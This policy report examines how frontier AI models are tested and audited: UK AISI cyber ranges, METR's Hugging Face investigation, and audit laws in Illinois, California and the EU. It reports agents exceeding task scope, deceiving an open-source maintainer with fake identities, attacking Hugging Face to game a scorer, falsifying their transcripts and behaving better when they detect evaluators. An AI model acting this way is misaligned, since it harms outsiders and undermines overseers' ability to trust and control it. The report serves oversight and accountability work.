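The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The earlier ranges had deliberately planted weaknesses, but this one had no planted route to its target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to complete the range.

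Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on the range in every run they finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

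The result comes with many qualifications. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended, though without passwords. The simulated company had no cloud services, real users or security staff to notice an intruder. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre still told British organisations to reassess their defences.

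### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of an old cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs affected each other. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

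In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in runs with correct instructions. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models, and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It had no system to monitor runs in real time.

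According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, the agent at first treated the internet as a possible simulation in its written reasoning, and later concluded that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, was probably real. The institute couldn't establish when the agent realised that its targets were real people.

Staff stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations live and reassessed their design. Most testing could then resume. The institute ran Zero Energy in November without internet access.

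Private testers have had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, mistakenly connected an evaluation that should have been isolated to the internet. Testing dangerous models with their safeguards off can cause harm, so somebody has to check the evaluators' precautions as well as the developers'.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Simulations let testers look for this kind of behaviour without exposing anyone to it. UK AISI based one on earlier incidents and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. It tested whether the model would go outside its task to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

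GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. That makes the 29.2% harder to interpret, since a person who got the same reply might also have felt entitled to go ahead. But even after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

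UK AISI published these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI released its own safety report on GPT-6 Astra. Early customers therefore didn't have the figures when they decided whether to use the model.

### A CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. The public account of the test is OpenAI's own, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

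CAISI's testers found two new security flaws. At first they thought other protections would keep attackers from using the flaws, but after further work they found a way past those protections that succeeded about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

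### How much a result can prove

A model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be able to do it. Many arguments that a model is safe assume that if it shows no sign of a dangerous capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) examines this assumption. In 2026 UK AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it allowed them more computing power.

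For this reason the institute describes its results as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's view that the two Astra models can probably do more than they showed. Scores can also be too high. The set-up error in Zero Energy made the range easier than intended, by an unknown amount. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend may get credit for a skill it doesn't have.

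*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also questions whether testers will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. UK AISI's experience in 2026 gives some support to that doubt. In April it couldn't say whether the best model could attack a well-defended network. By mid-November two models had beaten a range that it had expected to remain unbeaten into 2027. It had seen that models were improving quickly, but had not foreseen how soon they would beat the range.

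Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its recent research. The institute considers such awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra simulations. This awareness could distort the results in either direction, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave well for the testers' benefit, or might attack more freely because it thinks nobody would get hurt. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

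Even a perfect test of the model would reveal little about the company's security, management or internal use of AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent them. The institute has begun to examine some of these areas. In July 2026 it described attempts to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor AI internally. This is closer to an audit than most of its work, but it covers only one of a company's controls.

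### Whether findings have changed safeguards or releases

There is decent evidence that the institutes' findings have led developers to improve safeguards. OpenAI says that working with CAISI and UK AISI improved its security, and that it worked quickly on the flaws they found. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, told a reporter that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a government report that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. But that count doesn't show how many the developers repaired, and both the companies and the institutes have an interest in presenting their cooperation as a success.

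Safeguards have also become harder to break. The institute's red-teamers used to need minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. By December 2025 they needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, though they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institutes may deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards and there is no comparison group of similar models that no institute tested.

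The evidence about releases is much weaker. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. The four days in between might have allowed OpenAI to adjust a filter, but hardly to retrain a model. OpenAI replied to the published results that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires an extra security review for wider access. In TRT Haber's account of the reply, OpenAI did not link either precaution to the institute's findings.

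No published account of these tests describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what an institute found. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was its own, and the company announced it before UK AISI published any results.

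## Private auditors: who they are, what they do, and which laws call for them

Developers also let private organisations examine their models. Most of them test the models and report the results, much as the institutes do. Very few have audited a frontier developer in the strict sense of checking it against a stated standard. Illinois will nevertheless require such audits every year from 2028.

### The kinds of private auditor

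The best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own and studies agents that break their developers' rules. Its Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Apollo Research, which started as a non-profit, tests for scheming, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them.

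Transluce, a non-profit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and why. Krywko describes one of its experiments from August 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer. The effects were small on average, but they mean that auditors may see slightly better behaviour than the public gets. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

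Commercial testers sell their work to developers or businesses that use AI. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. Vals AI scores models on professional tasks, such as legal and financial work, which mainly helps companies decide which model to buy. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers depend on the wording of a prompt. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models.

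The large assurance firms, such as Deloitte and KPMG, come from financial auditing. They know how to trace a claim through a company's records and sign a formal opinion on it, but they have much less experience testing frontier models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, predicts that AI auditors will work much as these firms do. It cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after approving Enron's accounts as proof that an auditor has its reputation to protect. But that incentive did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against, and AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

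Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, is the closest current practice to a true audit. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A certifier checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, which reveals little about whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. The non-profits and commercial testers are better placed to judge that, but they usually have no agreed standard for passing or failing a company.

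### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from one another. No regulator ordered an outside inquiry. METR had been urging AI companies to let independent researchers investigate their most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations. On 28 July it described how an independent investigation could work, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to carry one out.

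METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that the two sides agreed on. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they had hidden their actions, whether they had worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

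Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

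The team didn't have most of this at first. On the first two visits it worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection in a draft report, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says it revised its report substantially as a result. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have published a much less reliable account, even if no one at OpenAI had hidden anything.

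To find out what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This method is a practical answer to the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, at least when an auditor has two sets of records to compare, though in this case both sets came from OpenAI.

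METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, and they looked for a way to cheat together. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. METR found that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account, had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

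Outsiders therefore corrected the public understanding of a serious incident within a month. But the agreement was limited, and METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. It also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would have needed answers to most of these questions.

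The investigators couldn't check everything they wanted to. They couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and, OpenAI said, its own researchers could no longer access it either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of data. They found no sign that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator permissions on the relevant system before OpenAI copied the data.

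The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had. The investigators checked samples by hand, and they argue that they couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI help. They are probably right, and future auditors will also have to choose between using AI help and covering less material.

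OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It says OpenAI removed nothing important, except where the text notes otherwise. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

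The investigation was not an audit, because METR was answering questions without a standard to apply and did not judge whether OpenAI had met its obligations. But METR's access to records and staff was closer to an auditor's than most model testing allows.

Misconfigured tests by Irregular, a private evaluator, led to intrusions into real systems. UK AISI had its own incident in July, so neither government nor private testers can claim to be the safer choice.

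### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the frontier companies. He promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the commitment.

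An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as staff made them and notice missing records while people still remembered what had happened, neither of which METR could do in six days. Verifying a slowdown would require this sort of access, because a test of a finished model can't show how quickly the company is working on the next one.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR's experience partly supports him, since its investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together. But Chiodo thinks Amodei's plan is naive, because evaluators who share an office and social life with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute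 recipe for cultural capture".

Amodei's terms would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These terms are stricter than METR's agreement with OpenAI, which let OpenAI remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic could still redact a lot, because much of what an evaluator learns inside an AI developer is proprietary in some sense. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

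It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, how long their appointments last, who can dismiss them, and what happens when they and the company disagree about a redaction. In September, OpenAI also published a procedure for reporting incidents, under which third-party auditors would help with the more complex cases. Like the pledges, this procedure is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that such steps are good but depend on the companies' goodwill.

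People also disagree about who should get the work. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the labs are well qualified to test models.

### What the laws require

Several laws now refer to outside assessment, but only the Illinois law requires companies to undergo an annual audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external testing but binds only the companies that sign it.

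| | Who must be examined? | Against what standard? | Who qualifies? | Who sees the result? | What does government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The law's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | The Attorney General enforces the law |
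| California SB 53 | Nobody | None for outside assessors | No rule | The public, through the developer's summaries | Receives reports on risks and incidents; can seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Standards that the state will identify | Organisations that the state designates | No rule on individual audits | Designates organisations and can withdraw their status |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The audited company | Keeps the register and investigates complaints |
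| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None for outside assessors | No rule | The public, through the developer's disclosures | Receives disclosures and incident reports; can seek penalties |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Current best practice in testing, and the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act |

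### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

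Illinois law requires a third-party audit of an AI developer's compliance, so DLA Piper (2026) is a little misleading when it calls the state the first to require third-party audits of AI models. From 2028 a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security, internal use of models and the use of third-party assessors. The law doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or which tests a developer must run, so the developer largely writes the standard that its auditor will apply.

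In the earlier example, a developer claims that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons. The auditor would check whether the company ran the tests promised in its framework and reviewed the results before release, as it had said it would. A company with a vague framework could easily pass. But the audit covers every duty in the same section of the law, including the duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably conclude that it has to examine whether the developer's claim is true, which might mean testing the model or commissioning tests. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so auditors may disagree about how thoroughly they need to check the claim.

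The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No public body approves the auditor in advance. An assurance firm that hired a few specialists could probably qualify, as could a technical evaluator that learned to audit.

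The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't specifically mention access to a model or its weights, so an auditor who wanted to test the model would have to argue that access was reasonably necessary.

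The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit.

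State officials can request access to the report, but the law allows the developer to redact their copy too, so they may see no more than the public does. Another clause exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to receive full copies sometimes, though the law doesn't specify how they would get them.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The higher penalty is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A bad audit would probably cost a developer more through lost customers and lawsuits than through fines.

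The audit provisions give CAISI no role. Illinois could, however, let developers comply with its law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent or stricter independent audits and incident reporting. CAISI's agreements wouldn't qualify, because they don't require an independent audit.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of the Illinois law. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state before a release how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by disclosing that it had used none. The law also provides for confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical incidents and the risks of using models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties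 for violations.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. For now, verification depends mostly on reports from companies and whistleblowers. The study concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar disclosure and incident-reporting duties, overseen by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It doesn't require audits either. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the earlier laws rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures, whereas Illinois adds independent verification. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted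 the same requirement in the California and New York laws, but neither final law kept it.

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, both dealing with auditors. GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organisations". The agency will consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough experts and is free of the assessed company's control. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set procedures for suspending an organisation, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, which could include tests that escape onto the internet.

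Designation is similar to accreditation, since a public authority vouches for the auditor's expertise. But the law expressly allows developers to operate without hiring a designated organisation or undergoing an audit. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes the bill as a framework for testing frontier models before release, but the enacted criteria refer to an AI system or model "in operation".

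Developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit than they would have had under an early draft of the law, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under that draft, if a state-approved body had certified a company's model, judges would have presumed that the company had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

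Under the second law, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures what a model can do probably would not have to register, but it would have to if it began to check whether a developer followed its own framework under SB 53.

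Registration is weaker evidence of competence than designation, because the state doesn't test auditors' competence before registering them. To register, auditors must describe their methods, list the standards they use and pay a fee. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. In their reports, they must state what they could not assess and where their evidence had gaps. The law doesn't require the audited company to publish the report it receives or send it to the state.

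Licensed accountants and their firms still have to register, but they can satisfy the rules on reporting and independence by following their profession's existing standards. This gives the large assurance firms a head start over technical evaluators, who will have to prepare for unfamiliar rules. If the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy.

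Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. California does vet them, though it does not require developers to be audited. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but neither law obliges it to, and California's designation scheme will only be getting started in the year the first Illinois audits fall due. Virginia may follow California's route. Its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law for AI auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

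### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Most leading American developers signed at least its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, as well as testing the models themselves. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. After release, signatories are to give outside evaluators free access to the model for testing, including versions with few safeguards.

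The rule on external testing has two exceptions. A developer may skip it if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens developers' incentive to offer them attractive terms.

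The code calls for evaluation of the model, whereas Illinois requires an audit of the company. Even if an external evaluator found that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, the developer would still decide by its own criteria whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The developer has to report its reasoning to the AI Office, along with any available reports from the external evaluators. If the Office is not satisfied, it can use its powers under the AI Act.

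## The case for government institutes auditing directly

Under the Illinois law and the EU's code of practice, developers choose who examines them and largely write the standard they must meet. Some people think this gives companies too much control and that a public body should check developers itself. Much of this debate has taken place in Britain, which has a respected institute but no law on frontier AI.

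### The four premises

Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt don't use it. If a model helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers, few of the victims would have a contract with the developer, and none would have had a say in how much risk the developer took. A private auditor reports first to the company's board, and then perhaps to investors, customers and insurers. These groups care about harm to outsiders mainly to the extent that it would cost the company money.

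*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Developers told the committee's MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But each company has its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges for itself whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

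This is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but a weaker reason for them to do the testing. For example, a legal limit on lead in drinking water protects the public whether a government or private laboratory tests the water.

Some tests also require classified knowledge, but only those for weapons and the more serious kinds of cyberattack. An auditor does not need a security clearance to check whether a manager left a bad result out of a summary for the board. Governments also clear private contractors for secret work, so a private evaluator might be able to do part of the classified testing.

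Government funding also makes institutes more independent, since their staff don't have to worry that a harsh report will lose them a client. At present this independence is only partial, because UK AISI still relies on developers for access to their models. A company that can withhold its next model has much the same power over the institute as a paying client has over a private firm. A legal right of access would reduce that power, so the argument from independence depends on the case for compelling developers to grant access. Public funding also doesn't protect an institute from politicians, as CAISI's staff found in 2026.

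Finally, only a state can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. *Guardrails for growth* argues that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about safety. Doubts about access go back to the institute's first months. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern about suggestions that some developers hadn't let the institute test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. The MPs wanted the next government to name any that had refused.

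A legislature can give private auditors some legal power, as Illinois did when it required developers to hand over the materials an auditor reasonably needs. But few people would want a private firm to make the final decision on banning a product. The premises strongly support government power over limits and releases, but they strongly support government testing only where the tests require secret information.

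### Three different proposals

Calls to strengthen UK AISI or put it "on a statutory footing" can mean at least three different things.

The mildest version would make the institute permanent in law and give it a right to see models, but no power to punish a company or stop a release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which the think tank wrote with people from industry, academia and civil society, comes close to this. At the time, the press was reporting that ministers planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run.

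The Tony Blair Institute supported the change of status. It wanted UK AISI to have operational freedom and limited political control, and cited as a warning the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which became less effective because it never got the independence the government had planned. Its paper left the details of model access for regulators or expert bodies to settle later.

It also argued against making UK AISI the main auditor. Companies would be responsible for showing that their systems were safe and legal, perhaps by hiring private assurance firms. The institute would develop the standards for those firms to use. UK AISI could still test models and assess developers' safety practices, but only where this advanced its scientific work.

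ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes much further. ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, wants to make UK AISI the regulator and have it issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to present plans for reducing the risks, including how to shut the system down. Data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence and have to check who their customers were. A data centre running exactly at that limit would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the scheme would cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model. Products built on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically unless the product made the model significantly more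 capable.

The regulator could also ban models of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. Burnham warned in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* that AI may be close to developing with little or no human involvement. If he is right, the ban on improving other AI systems would affect frontier developers very soon. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down.

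ControlAI says the government has already promised to turn UK AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. The Tony Blair Institute's proposal would also make it statutory, but without enforcement powers. A promise of statutory status therefore doesn't commit the government to creating a licensing authority.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also wants one body to test AI systems and enforce the rules, but would create a new one. Its proposal, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), responds to a wider set of problems, including discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, explain that this body would oversee AI in every sector, test new systems before they reached the market, and withdraw risky ones. They doubt that a single regulator would know enough about fields as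 different as healthcare and legal services.

The third proposal is to keep UK AISI as a scientific body and set up a separate regulator that draws on its work. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms were identified, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

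The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion on 18 November. It named ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

- no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds
- no statutory powers of access to models
- no independent verification of safety claims
- weak controls on training, internal use and containment
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
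- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company couldn't control. Developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

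Those evaluators could be UK AISI, private firms or both, so the committee's plan is a case for public enforcement but not necessarily for public auditing.

Suppose UK AISI's red-teamers get past a new model's biological safeguards in 3 of 200 serious attacks, and the developer wants to release it anyway. If the institute had only a right of access, it could tell ministers and the public, but the release would go ahead. Under ControlAI's plan, the body that ran the attacks could also order the model's shutdown. Under the committee's plan, the institute would pass its evidence to the regulator, which would compare it with the limit ministers had set and could delay the release.

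### Whether enforcement would end cooperation

The Tony Blair Institute opposed making UK AISI a regulator because it thought the institute would lose its position as a trusted technical body. That concern is plausible. A developer that gives the institute access to a model without safeguards, and lets its engineers talk to the testers, now risks little worse than an embarrassing report. If the testers could halt a launch, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer. A law can force a company to hand over specified documents, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer strange results that nobody thought to ask about.

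Supporters of enforcement can reply that cooperation is already unreliable. UK AISI went without access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 even though it had no enforcement powers that could have discouraged the company from cooperating. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that UK AISI's work is disconnected from regulatory action, so no one acts to prevent the risks it finds. The threat of a fine for concealment might also make companies more open. The EU AI Office combines informal dialogue with the power to fine, so its experience should eventually show whether that power makes companies more or less open overall.

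Creating a separate regulator is one way to avoid the problem. The Tony Blair Institute cited the National Data Guardian, who advises on health data and is legally independent of the health department. The Guardian has no enforcement powers because those belong to the Information Commissioner's Office. The institute accepted that frontier AI might eventually need its own regulator, and reported disagreement about how soon.

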